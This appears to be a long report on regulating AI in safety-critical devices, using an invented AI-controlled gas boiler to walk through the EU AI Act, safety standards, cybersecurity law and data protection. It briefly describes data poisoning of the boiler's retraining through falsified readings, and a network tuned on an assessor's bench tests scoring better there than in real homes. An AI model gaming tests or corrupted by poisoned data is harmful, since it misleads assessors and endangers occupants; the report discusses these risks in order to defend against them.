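A network learns from examples, so its training data largely replace the written specification used for ordinary software. *Article 10* of the EU AI Act requires training, validation and test data that suit the system's purpose, represent the conditions of use well enough and contain as few errors and gaps as possible. The data must also reflect the setting in which the system will work. Data from 400 flats in a mild coastal city would be weak evidence that the boiler is safe to sell in an Alpine village, where the air is colder and thinner.

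Article 10 requires the provider to state its assumptions about what the data measure. For the boiler, the crucial assumption is that the air ratio can be inferred from the flame current. This holds only on one side of the current's peak, so the maker should also record the oxygen or carbon monoxide in the flue. The provider must also look for gaps in the data. Healthy boilers produce almost no examples of blocked intakes, so the maker will have to create them deliberately.

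Monthly retraining narrows the data further, because each new version learns from boilers whose air ratio the previous version chose. After a few months at 1.15, recent data contain few examples of a flame at 1.30. Article 15 of the Act requires providers of systems that continue to learn after sale to address such feedback loops. A maker could argue that a model retrained in its own cloud and then shipped as an update is not "continuing to learn". Article 10 applies either way, and requires providers to examine the data for biases that could affect health and safety, especially where outputs influence later inputs.

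Article 15 also requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the maker must declare in the instructions. Average error would be a bad measure, because a network that picks λ within 0.01 of the ideal on average over millions of seconds can still be 0.2 off in the minute when leaves block the intake.

Testing a hazard directly is much more efficient than waiting for it. If one boiler in 1,000 suffers a blocked intake in a given year, thirty million hours would include only three or four blockages, and a network that mishandled seven out of eight blockages would still meet the target. If engineers instead block the intake 300 times on a bench and the boiler never produces too much carbon monoxide, they can be 95% confident that it mishandles fewer than 1% of similar blockages. The bench test takes weeks, but it provides no evidence about hazards that nobody listed, and engineers have to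 repeat it for any update that changes the air ratio.

### Why the older safety standards fit badly

IEC 61508 treats a software mistake as a systematic fault, one that recurs whenever the same conditions recur. It controls such faults by prescribing development methods, which get stricter as the integrity level rises, instead of measuring a failure rate. If those methods worked for neural networks, a maker would not need 30 million hours of testing.

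Existing safety standards mostly do not account for machine learning. The best-studied case is ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, which *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018) describes as the automotive derivative of IEC 61508. It grades each hazardous event by its severity, how often people are exposed to it and how well a driver could control it. The result is an automotive safety integrity level from A to D, with D the most demanding. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) points out that the software part of the standard assumes that people create software by programming.

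*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) assesses which of the standard's 75 software techniques still work for neural networks. Many do, mostly because they treat the software as a closed box, such as testing values at the edge of the permitted range or guessing likely errors. Deliberately injecting faults also works. Walk-throughs, in which engineers step through the code together, do not work because nobody can tell how a network will behave by reading its weights. The strongly recommended techniques that still work mostly belong to the lower safety levels, so the standard is least helpful for systems whose failure is most dangerous.

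Testers use structural coverage to check that their tests have exercised every branch of a program. This check can become almost meaningless without anyone noticing when the program is a simple neural network. Such a network carries out nearly the same multiplications and additions for every input, so a single test can reach close to full coverage.

A second mismatch is that ISO 26262 covers faults, where something in the car breaks or has been programmed wrongly. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) explains that ISO 21448 fills this gap. It covers the safety of the intended functionality, where harm comes from a function that works as built but isn't good enough for the situation. The boiler running at λ = 1.15 with a partly blocked intake is an example.

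ISO/PAS 8800 extends both standards to AI in road vehicles. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), ISO/PAS 8800 derives the AI's safety requirements from several sources, including a definition of the input space (the range of conditions the model must handle) and any weaknesses found in operation. A boiler's input space would cover gas quality, outdoor temperature, altitude and flue length.

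*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) shows how to divide the safety work for an AI that estimates the charge left in a car battery. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the model and the AI system around it, while ISO 26262 covers the complete function and its non-AI parts. The boiler is similar because it also uses a few simple sensors to infer something it can't measure directly. Under the same division, its gas valve and circuit board would go through ordinary functional safety, and only the network would need the newer methods.

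UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, leaves the choice of methods more open and requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is safe enough for its use. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) compared the standards and found that UL 4600 explicitly names problems such as inputs designed to fool a network, and requires rigorous justification of safety claims. The paper rated ISO/PAS 8800 the most comprehensive on machine learning, but concluded that no combination of the standards fully covers the weaknesses of neural networks.

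A safety case requires a maker to explain why its evidence is enough, but a persuasive writer can make thin evidence look adequate. AMLAS gives guidance on building a safety case for machine learning. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) stresses AMLAS's point that the argument only makes sense for the whole system in its real setting. For the boiler, a claim about the network's accuracy would mean little unless the argument also covered the flue, the sensors and the building.

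None of the vehicle standards applies to a boiler. The closest general document is ISO/IEC TR 5469, which, according to Standards Australia, has an annex on which of IEC 61508's software techniques suit AI. But it is a technical report, so it provides information and does not set requirements. A fuller successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is being developed. ISS's *ISO/IEC CD TS 22440-3*, a page from the Serbian standards institute, shows that the part with worked examples was still a committee draft in April 2026.

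### Adding a safeguard without AI

Standards Australia's *ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024* (2024) describes another arrangement, in which a safety function without AI protects equipment that an AI controls. For the boiler, this could be a separate carbon monoxide sensor wired to a simple circuit that closes the gas valve when the carbon monoxide level exceeds a fixed limit. The older standards suit such a circuit well. Article 15 of the AI Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as one way to achieve robustness but does not require them.

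The safeguard also makes the statistics manageable. Suppose the maker shows that the network, left to itself, lets carbon monoxide rise too high less than once in 100,000 hours. That takes 300,000 failure-free hours, or 50 boilers running for about 250 days. Suppose it also triggers the cut-off 300 times without a miss, which shows that the cut-off fails less than 1% of the time. Together the two figures give one dangerous failure in 10 million hours, the original target, in under a year instead of 68. (The confidence in both figures at once is at least 90%, slightly lower than in either alone.)

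Multiplying the figures is valid only if the network and the cut-off fail for unrelated reasons. If they share a carbon monoxide sensor, as in this boiler, one drifting sensor makes both fail. A remote update that can change the cut-off's limit creates the same problem. Three hundred trips with new sensors are also weak evidence about sensors that have spent eight years in a flue, so the cut-off needs regular testing.

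*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) applies the idea to cars. Its FAME framework adds a monitor that checks an AI component against formally specified safety requirements while the component runs, and keeps an audit log. An assessor can then verify the monitor under ISO 26262 even though the network inside the component remains opaque.

A separate safety mechanism that limits the AI works best when a simple instrument can detect the danger and the device has a safe state to fall back on. A boiler can measure carbon monoxide and turn itself off, although losing heat in winter can endanger a frail tenant. A car at motorway speed cannot safely switch itself off, and no cheap sensor can detect when the lane-keeping model mistakes a tar seam for a lane marking. For an insulin pump, a cap on the dose protects against too much insulin but not too little.

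### Documenting it, and the missing European standards

Article 11 of the AI Act requires the maker to draw up technical documentation before sale to demonstrate compliance. The documentation covers the design, data, tests and their results, and risk management. Small and medium-sized companies can use a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. In July 2026 the EU extended this option to companies that have just outgrown that category.

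The Act's *Article 12* also requires automatic logs over the system's lifetime that help to identify risks and substantial modifications. It lists minimum contents only for certain biometric systems, so the boiler's maker has to decide what to log. A useful log would hold the air ratio chosen, the flame current, the carbon monoxide reading, every trip of the cut-off and the model version, which is needed to connect a poisoning to an update.

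Under *Article 13* of the Act, the instructions must give the deployer, here the housing association, the accuracy it can expect, the circumstances that could reduce it, the human oversight measures and the maintenance the system needs. A specific warning such as "the control unit has not been tested on flues longer than ten metres" would help the tenants more than a page on the benefits of AI. A family that buys the boiler for its own house has to rely instead on the instructions that gas appliance law requires.

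Harmonised standards are supposed to turn all this into specific technical steps. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains what a maker gains by following one: once the Official Journal has referenced the standard, an authority that doubts the product's compliance has to disprove it. The Commission requested AI standards in ten areas. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, listed the main drafts in July 2026:

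| Subject | Article | European standard | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 | Draft |
| Data quality and bias | 10 | prEN 18284, prEN 18283 | Drafts |
| Logging | 12 | prEN 18229-1 | Draft |
| Transparency | 13 | prEN 18229-2 | Draft |
| Accuracy | 15 | prEN 18281, for computer vision | Draft |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282 | Draft |
| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286:2026 | Published |
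| Conformity assessment | 43 | prEN 18285 | Draft |

According to the European Parliament, no others had followed by October. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, reports that the Official Journal published the reference to the quality management standard, EN 18286, on 14 October. The standard helps a company show that it has procedures for developing, documenting and checking its AI, but a company can follow all of them and still choose an air ratio that is too low for a boiler. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), an announcement by the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, therefore exaggerates, at least for boilers, when it says "This standard changes everything."

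In October 2025 the standards bodies decided to speed up the other standards by letting drafts skip the final formal vote if the public enquiry goes well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) states that comments from that enquiry will go into the next version. Makers will get standards sooner, but a first edition may contain mistakes that experts have already pointed out.

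### Three ways to approve a product

The EU relies on an outside assessor for products like the boiler. Under the amended Article 43 of the AI Act, the notified body that examines the appliance under gas law also checks the AI requirements and the quality management system. It can see the training and test data, demand more tests and run its own if the maker's tests are unconvincing. As a last resort, it can ask for access to the trained model.

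There may not be enough qualified assessors in time. The European Union lets existing notified bodies assess AI provisionally, on certain conditions, but they have to apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. According to a recital, this provisional power lasts 18 months from July 2026. If that is right, the power would end six months before the boiler's AI duties begin, and a notified body that knows gas appliances well could not approve the AI until it was designated.

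The best-known failure of the EU model involved breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse, which passed its notified body's audits for years while filling many of them with industrial silicone. The French regulator discovered this in 2010, after an increase in reports of ruptures. Such audits are good at finding missing analyses and weak procedures but poor at detecting that a product differs from its file. A boiler whose model is retrained every month also comes to differ from its file, even though no one has committed fraud.

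American carmakers certify their own vehicles, although NHTSA buys some cars and tests them against the federal standards. Those standards cover things like brakes, lights and crash protection, and contain little about how a learned driving model should behave. The system therefore depends on finding problems after sale. This can be quick when drivers notice the problem. The maker of the Jeeps that lost drive power declared a defect within a week of the first reports. It was far slower with Takata's airbag inflators, whose propellant deteriorated over years of heat and humidity until some exploded and killed people. A problem with low-level carbon monoxide would more likely be found slowly, as with the airbags, because few tenants would know there was anything to report.

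In the US, the FDA itself reviews the evidence for medical devices. It lets most moderate-risk devices onto the market if the maker shows that they are substantially equivalent to an existing one, and asks for stronger evidence, usually from clinical trials, for the riskiest. Both automated insulin pumps whose recalls are described above had FDA authorisation. One misread the glucose trend only when the sensor link dropped out while glucose was very high. A reviewer reading a summary of test results is unlikely to spot such a fault unless someone has tested that combination.

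These cases cannot show which model is best. Recalls cover only the dangerous designs that reached the market, and neither the FDA nor the notified bodies publish a full list of the ones they stopped. Review before sale seems likely to be most valuable where failures are hard to see, because complaints will not expose them.

All three models also rely heavily on tests that the maker designed. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions approval in Europe and the United States because their software recognised the official test and behaved differently on the road. Researchers discovered this by measuring cars in traffic. A neural network could cause a milder version of this problem without anyone intending it. If the maker tuned it on the same bench tests that the assessor repeats, it will perform better on those tests than in a real flat. An assessor should therefore keep some test conditions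 secret from the maker.

In Britain, approved bodies take the place of notified bodies for gas appliances, and they have no separate AI requirements to check. South Korea's AI Basic Act requires companies with high-impact AI to plan for risks and keep documents. It encourages certification before sale but does not require it.

### Designing against attack

An attacker can also cause a dangerous failure. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets design requirements for products with digital elements, which apply from 11 December 2027, almost eight months before the AI Act's rules for the boiler. The Cyber Resilience Act applies to each unit, whereas the AI Act exempts later units of a model that was already on sale. Units sold in 2028 must therefore meet the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements even if the boiler model was launched in mid-2027.

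The maker has to assess the security risks and design the product accordingly. It may not ship the boiler with known exploitable vulnerabilities, and the default settings have to be secure. The boiler has to control access, protect the integrity of its data and commands, and expose as few points of attack as possible. Its essential functions must keep working after an incident, and the maker must be able to fix vulnerabilities through security updates, which install automatically by default where that suits the product. The Act covers the boiler and the factory robot but excludes cars and medical devices such as the insulin pump, because they have their own cybersecurity rules.

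Security patches should be installed quickly, but an automatic update that changes the boiler's air ratio should wait until someone has checked the change with an analyser. The Cyber Resilience Act requires makers to deliver security updates separately from other changes where this is technically feasible. The boiler's maker could then patch its network software overnight and hold back the new combustion model until it had repeated the bench tests.

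AI exposes a device to new kinds of attack. Article 15 of the AI Act lists data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the training data, and adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model give wrong outputs. The boiler is vulnerable to poisoning because its maker retrains the model on data from customers' homes. An attacker who controlled a few dozen boilers could send false readings that make a low air ratio look harmless, and the next update would spread the error to every customer's boiler. A cut-off that no remote command can change would limit the damage.

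Compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act can also satisfy the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. Springlex's *Article 12 High-risk AI systems* (2024), a copy of the provision, shows that this does not extend to accuracy and robustness. The European Union's recital adds that the rule applies only as far as the maker's declaration of conformity covers the AI Act's requirements. A declaration that covers passwords and encryption but not poisoning should therefore not be enough. The draft standard prEN 18282, described in StandICT.eu's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, will cover poisoning and adversarial examples, but until it is ready each maker has to decide what protection is adequate.

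Britain's rules for consumer connected products are much narrower. Since April 2024 they have banned universal default passwords and required makers to publish a contact for reporting vulnerabilities and the minimum period for which they will provide security updates. In the US, the FDA has been able since 2023 to refuse an application for a connected medical device if the application lacks a plan for handling vulnerabilities or a list of the device's software components.

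## Handling the personal data the device collects

Much of the evidence that a boiler is safe comes from readings taken in people's homes, and those readings also show when a family showers, sleeps and goes away. The maker must therefore comply with data protection law as well as its safety duties. When the European Union reworded Article 2(7) of the AI Act in July 2026, it left the GDPR and the ePrivacy Directive (an EU law on the confidentiality of communications and of people's devices) intact, apart from narrow permissions for bias testing and supervised trials. A duty to log the boiler's behaviour does not override the rules on collecting personal data.

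### Whether the data are personal

The GDPR covers any information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the truck maker Scania, that a vehicle identification number is personal data for anyone who can reasonably link it to a person. The invented boiler sends its maker a serial number and no name, but the housing association can link that number to a tenant through its rent records. The maker usually can too, through a warranty form, an app account or the installer's job sheet.

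The Court refined this in September 2025, in a dispute involving the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency for failing banks. It held that pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, may not be personal for a recipient who has no realistic way to find out who the codes stand for. If the maker passes coded flame readings to the company that trains its network, the readings may not be personal data for that company, though they remain so for the maker. The maker must still tell tenants who will receive the data, because the Court assessed that duty from the data collector's position.

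Temperature readings can together reveal private facts about a household, even if each looks harmless alone. *Digital Privacy in IoT* (Girija, Pawar and colleagues, 2026) sorts the privacy risks of connected devices into five groups, and the boiler mainly raises the risks of behavioural tracking and inference. Hot water before dawn for one month a year can suggest a religious fast, and heating that runs all night can suggest illness. The GDPR gives extra protection to data about health, religion and some other matters, and the Court held in 2022 that this protection covers data that reveal them indirectly. A temperature log is probably not health data just because someone could guess at a resident's health from it. If the maker's software labels a household "probably housebound", it has created health data, whereas an insulin pump records health data from the start.

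### Who is responsible

The maker and the association are joint controllers if they decide together why and how to use the data. The threshold is low. In 2019 the Court held that an online clothes shop, Fashion ID, shared responsibility for data that a Facebook button on its site collected, although the shop never saw the data. A landlord that installs boilers knowing that they report occupancy to the maker could be in the same position, even if its staff never look at the data.

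The cloud host is a processor, meaning it handles the data on a controller's instructions. If it uses the occupancy patterns for its own product, it becomes a controller for that use.

### A legal basis for each use

A controller needs one of six legal bases in Article 6 of the GDPR: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, the protection of someone's life, a public task, or legitimate interests that the person's own interests do not outweigh. It must choose one for each purpose, because a basis that fits a safety function may not fit marketing.

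Consent is a poor legal basis for a safety function because it must be freely given and people can withdraw it at any time. A tenant who needs the flat is hardly free to refuse the landlord, and one who did refuse would lose the carbon monoxide monitoring. The maker cannot rely on a contract either, because the tenant's contract is with the association. Under the GDPR's recitals, protecting life is a basis only where no other fits. It would cover giving an ambulance crew the carbon monoxide readings from a flat where someone has collapsed, but probably not years of routine monitoring.

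The remaining legal bases are legal obligation and legitimate interests. Once the AI Act's duties for high-risk products apply in August 2028, the maker can rely on legal obligation for the logs and monitoring those duties require. For other safety uses, it must rely on legitimate interests and show that its interest is real, that it needs the data, and that the tenants' interests do not outweigh its own. Preventing poisoning easily meets this test if the maker collects only the data needed for that purpose.

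Using personal data to save gas is harder to justify. In 2023 the Court ruled, in a case involving Meta, that a company can rely on a contract only for processing that is objectively indispensable to that contract. A boiler can heat a flat without learning when the tenant comes home, so consent through an opt-in switch is the safest basis for the occupancy model. Legitimate interests might cover retraining the combustion model, but tenants can then object, and the maker has to stop using their data unless it has compelling grounds to continue. Tenants have an absolute right to object to direct marketing.

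### Reading data from the device

Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive applies before any of this. It requires consent to store or read any information, personal or not, on someone's terminal equipment. The rule is best known for cookie banners, but the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, confirmed in 2024 guidelines that it also covers connected devices. The only exceptions are storing or reading information for the sole purpose of transmitting a communication, or because it is strictly necessary for an online service that the user explicitly asked for.

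According to the Board, software that uses data locally does not trigger the rule as long as the data stay on the device. The network that sets the air ratio therefore needs no consent, but the cloud model does unless an exception applies. This gives makers a legal as well as a technical reason to keep processing on the device. *Toward Youth-Centered Privacy-by-Design in Smart Devices* (Campbell, Sheikho Al Jasem and Shrestha, 2026), a review of 122 studies, found that on-device processing significantly reduced exposure but that few products used it.

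Article 5(3) has no exception for legal duties, so a tenant can refuse to let the maker read data from the boiler even if a law requires the maker to monitor its boilers after sale. The phrase "asked for" is also hard to apply, because the association chose the boiler and it was already there when the tenant moved in. The tenant seems to be the person whose consent counts if the boiler uses the tenant's Wi-Fi, but this is much less clear if it uses the maker's own SIM card.

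| Use of the boiler's data | Legal basis that fits best | Consent to read the device? |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the air ratio on the boiler | Legitimate interests, if the readings are personal | No, the data stay on the device |
| Sending a carbon monoxide alert | Legitimate interests | No, if the tenant asked for alerts; otherwise unclear |
| Fault reports that the law requires | Legal obligation | Probably, despite the legal duty |
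| Heating the flat before people return | Consent | Not separately, if the tenant switched it on |
| Retraining the shared combustion model | Legitimate interests | Yes |
| Advertising a service plan | Consent | Yes |

### When a device's action is a decision about a person

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result. Decisions that use health data need explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest.

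The Court has interpreted this rule in two credit cases. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated the probability that a person would repay, and a bank refused that person a loan. SCHUFA argued that only the bank had made a decision. In December 2023 the Court held that calculating the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The Court reasoned that otherwise the agency would escape the rule, while the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

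In the second case, a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked how the check worked, the dispute reached the Court, which held in February 2025 that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not meet this requirement, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the material to the regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

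Both rulings concerned scores and contracts, so it is less clear whether a physical act can be a "decision". The Court defines the word broadly, to include acts that can affect a person in many ways, and the GDPR's recitals mention a "measure". Injury is also a more significant effect than losing a phone contract. The main difficulty is that Article 22 concerns the processing of personal data, which many safety functions hardly use.

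Article 22 probably does not cover a car's decision to brake for a pedestrian. If the car detects an obstacle by radar, it may process no personal data. A camera image of a recognisable person is personal data, but the car would brake in the same way for anyone. Article 22 probably does not cover the boiler shutting off the gas because of a carbon monoxide reading either, since the reading describes the flue rather than a person. The rights under Article 22 would also be of little help to the pedestrian, since nobody can contest a braking decision in the half-second before impact.

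Shutting off heat because the occupancy model predicts that a flat is empty is different, because the system bases its action on how the tenant lives. Losing heat for an hour isn't comparable to being refused a loan, but losing it for a January weekend might be for someone who is frail. Whether Article 22 applies could therefore depend on the tenant's health, which the maker doesn't know and would need a special justification to find out. The strongest case for applying it is the alert that the model holds back in flat 212. A court might object that withholding an alert is not a decision, but it would be odd if a company could avoid Article 22 by programming a system to do nothing.

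The insulin pump fits the wording best because it processes one person's health data and makes decisions that could kill them, usually with no human involved. Explicit consent can make this lawful, but the right to human intervention has to work in practice, for example through an override button and access to a clinician, because a delivered dose cannot be reversed.

Under SCHUFA, a device maker may be taking the decision itself if its cloud marks flats as empty and the association's heating system acts on the mark without a check. After the Austrian ruling, the maker would then have to explain, for example, that using hot water once before ten o'clock would have changed the result.

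Britain has loosened its version of the rule. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has let companies take significant automated decisions on almost any legal basis, including legitimate interests, if they tell people about the decision and let them challenge it and obtain human intervention. A landlord could therefore let software cut the heating in flats it classed as empty without asking anyone first. The protections would apply only after the decision, when a frail tenant might already have spent the night in the cold. Decisions using health data remain tightly restricted, so those made by an insulin pump still need explicit consent or a similarly strong justification.

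### Guests, passers-by and other people in the home

When the tenant's sister sleeps in flat 212, the data shows an extra shower and a warmer bedroom. Nobody asked for her consent, and the tenant cannot give it for her. She has the same rights under the GDPR as a customer, so the maker needs a legal basis other than consent, in practice legitimate interests or a legal obligation. The maker must also consider people who could not have expected their data to be collected.

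Informing guests is harder. In December 2025 the Court held that a Stockholm transport company had to inform people at the time its ticket inspectors filmed them with body cameras, although a short notice could come first and the details later. A boiler maker could put a label on the boiler, but guests would rarely see it inside a cupboard. Consent at purchase is also weak for children in the household. In one study that Campbell and colleagues reviewed, teenagers aged 13 to 16 found privacy policies incomprehensible and wanted simple switches and notices at the moment of use.

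Private owners are exempt from the GDPR for purely household activities, but the exemption is narrow. The Court ruled in 2014 that it did not cover a Czech homeowner whose security camera also filmed the public footpath. The exemption does not cover the device's maker.

Cars film many strangers, and some Asian countries have written specific rules for this. Since 2023, South Korea has let cars and robots film in public if they make it obvious, for instance with lights, sounds or signs, and the people filmed do not object. China's 2021 rules on car data favour processing it inside the vehicle. Carmakers must anonymise images of people outside the car, for example by blurring faces, if they send them out of the vehicle without those people's consent. The Chinese rule protects pedestrians better, because few people crossing a road will notice a light on a car and object in time.

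### Collecting little and keeping enough

The GDPR requires controllers to collect only the personal data they need and to delete it when the purpose ends, and sets no fixed retention periods. But someone who has been poisoned needs detailed records, often long after the event.

Federated learning and differential privacy reduce the exposure of personal data. In federated learning, each boiler trains a copy of the model on its own readings and sends back only the changes to the model. Differential privacy adds random noise, so that including any one home changes the probability of any given result by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε (epsilon) measures the privacy loss. At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.1. Under the simplest accounting the losses add up, so 24 monthly updates at 0.1 each give ε = 2.4 and a factor of about 11. The noise also hides the most useful readings for training, which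 come from unusual homes such as the one flat with a blocked intake.

These methods protect data used for training, but they do not help to explain a particular accident. Georgiades (2026), in *IoXT*, proposes a standard under which an investigator should be able to trace every safety-relevant action back to the decision that authorised it and the sensor readings behind it. If a device never recorded which model version was running, nobody can establish it with certainty afterwards. Georgiades measures completeness as the number of links the investigator can verify divided by the number required. For the boiler, the required links might be the flame reading, the sensor's calibration, the model version, the air ratio chosen, the command and the fan's response. If the model version is missing, the score is 5/6, and the standard would require the maker to mark the action as degraded.

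Georgiades suggests keeping data from the relevant period only when something serious happens, and using summaries or cryptographic fingerprints for the rest.

Cars already work in a similar way. EU law has required event data recorders in new types of car since July 2022 and in all new cars since July 2024. A recorder continuously overwrites its memory until it detects a crash, then saves a few seconds of data, such as speed, braking and the state of the safety systems. The driver can't switch it off. To protect privacy, lawmakers barred it from storing the last four digits of the vehicle's identification number or anything else that identifies the car or owner. National authorities can use the data for accident research and analysis.

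The privacy protection is weaker than it looks, since investigators usually know who owns the crashed car they take the recorder from. Still, it prevents anyone from building a database of drivers. In the United States, the Driver Privacy Act of 2015 makes the data the property of the car's owner or lessee, and others generally need consent or a court order to access them. In December 2024 NHTSA adopted a rule extending the pre-crash recording from 5 seconds to 20, because 5 seconds was often too short to capture the actions that led to the crash.

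A crash recorder shows what the car did but little about why a model chose that action. A recorder for the boiler would also need to keep data for much longer, because carbon monoxide can build up over hours. As an invented example, suppose the boiler records 32 bytes every second and keeps 72 hours of data. That takes about 8 megabytes, which is cheap to store. The data would stay in the flat until the carbon monoxide reading crossed a limit.

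This design fails in two kinds of case. Low levels of carbon monoxide over a whole winter might never trigger it, so the maker should also keep a daily maximum and the model version for much longer. And if the occupancy model suppressed an alert in flat 212, the crucial evidence is its stored estimate of who was at home, which is also the most intimate data the boiler holds. Deleting that estimate each night would protect the tenants' privacy but destroy the record of what went wrong. A reasonable compromise is to keep it only for moments when it changed a safety action.

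The AI Act requires providers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Six months is short for someone who connects last winter's headaches with the boiler only when the next winter starts, and EU liability claims can arrive years later. Under Article 18 of the GDPR, people who need their personal data for a legal claim can require the controller to keep data that it would otherwise delete, provided they ask before the deletion.

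### Who can get the data

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives users of connected products a right to the data their use generates. They can get the data free of charge, in real time where feasible, or have the maker send it to someone else, such as an independent repairer. Products that go on sale after 12 September 2026 must make the data accessible by design. A user is someone who owns the product or has a contractual right to use it for a time. That covers the association and probably the tenants, but not the sister, who has to use her GDPR right of access to her own personal data.

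The Data Act covers raw and lightly processed readings and generally excludes what a company infers from them. Under that Act, the tenant could therefore get the flame current but not the conclusion that the flat was empty. That conclusion is personal data, so the tenant can get it under the GDPR. An injured person may need both laws to obtain a complete record. The association can't use the Data Act to watch its tenants, because it needs a GDPR basis to receive data about them.

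Article 4(8) lets companies refuse requests for trade secrets in exceptional cases if they can show that disclosure is highly likely to cause serious economic damage, and they must notify the national authority when they refuse, as the Council of the EU's *Guidance for further work* (2026) explains. Companies can also agree with users to limit access that would undermine the product's legal security requirements and so seriously endanger people, though read-only access to a fault log should rarely do that.

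### Using sensitive data to test for bias

Suppose the occupancy model often marks the flats of bedridden tenants as empty because these tenants use little hot water. They are the least able to leave if carbon monoxide rises. To find the error, someone has to compare the model's mistakes for disabled tenants with its mistakes for other tenants, which requires health data.

Article 4a of the AI Act, which the European Union added in July 2026, allows providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data in exceptional cases. The processing must be strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and is allowed only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. Providers must restrict reuse and access, use strong security such as pseudonymisation, record why they needed the data, and delete them once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. They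 may not pass the data to anyone else.

The Article replaces an earlier permission that covered only providers of high-risk systems. It also covers deployers and providers of other AI, where biases are likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or cause illegal discrimination. This matters for the boiler because the association may already know which tenants are disabled. Giving that list to the maker would be risky under the ban on sharing, but the association could run the comparison itself and send the maker only the error rates. However, Article 4a(2) doesn't require anyone to run such a test, and a small landlord is unlikely to volunteer.

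### The United States: consent after the fact

The United States has no general federal privacy law, and companies that mishandle device data mostly face the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Its main case on connected cars concerned General Motors and its OnStar service. According to the FTC, the company collected precise locations, in some cases every three seconds, and records of hard braking, speeding and late-night driving through a feature called Smart Driver. It sold this data to consumer reporting agencies, whose reports insurers used to set prices and refuse cover. Many drivers did not know they had signed up for Smart Driver.

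The FTC finalised its order against GM in January 2026. The order bars GM from disclosing location or driving data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. For the order's full 20 years, GM must get express consent before collecting or sharing connected-car data, with exceptions such as telling emergency services where a car is. It must also let customers see and delete their data, and switch off location tracking if the car's technology allows it.

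The exception for emergencies is sensible and resembles the European distinction between safety and marketing. The order's main weakness is that it binds only one company and came after years of sales. Its rules also depend on the driver's consent, which does not cover passengers or people who borrow the car.

The gap is wider for health data. The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, applies to healthcare providers, insurers and the companies that work for them, so it protects a glucose reading in a hospital's records but usually not the same reading held by a company that sells sensors directly to shoppers. The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule makes many such companies report unauthorised disclosures, but it does not limit what they collect. Some states go further. Washington's My Health My Data Act requires consent to collect health data beyond what a requested service needs, and lets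 individuals sue.

### The EU's unfinished data reform

Unlike the Digital Omnibus on AI, the separate omnibus on data rules is not yet law. The European Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, and EU governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Negotiations can start only then, so current law still governs the boiler.

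The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data. EU member states refused and would add rules on pseudonymisation instead (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). An earlier compromise would write the Court's 2025 reasoning about pseudonymised data into the GDPR (Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII (Digital)*, 2026). The boiler maker would know more clearly what data its model supplier may receive, but it would still be a controller.

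AI training would change more. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the governments' text includes a new Article 88 bis that lets companies rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. In June the Council's presidency had rejected a special article, partly because it might prejudge the balancing of interests in individual cases. That objection still applies, because makers already rely on legitimate interests and the new article would mostly strengthen their position when a tenant argues that monthly retraining goes too far.

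The Commission proposed moving the rule on device access into the GDPR for personal data and keeping it in the ePrivacy Directive for other data (Kennedys, *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*). EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would invite disputes about which data are personal and wanted one rule for both. BSA, a software industry group, wanted companies to be able to use any GDPR legal basis, without needing consent for low-risk purposes such as security. EDRi is right about the boundary, since a boiler's flame current could be personal data or not, depending on who holds the address list. But requiring strict consent for everything would let a single refusal block safety monitoring.

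The governments kept one rule in the ePrivacy Directive and added exceptions, including one for the security of the user's device. That exception would help a manufacturer send patches without consent. It is unclear whether it would also cover a carbon monoxide check, which protects the occupants rather than the device. German uses the same word, *Sicherheit*, for security and safety, so readers of different language versions could reach different answers. An explicit exception for functions that protect life and physical safety, limited to the data they need, would settle the question.

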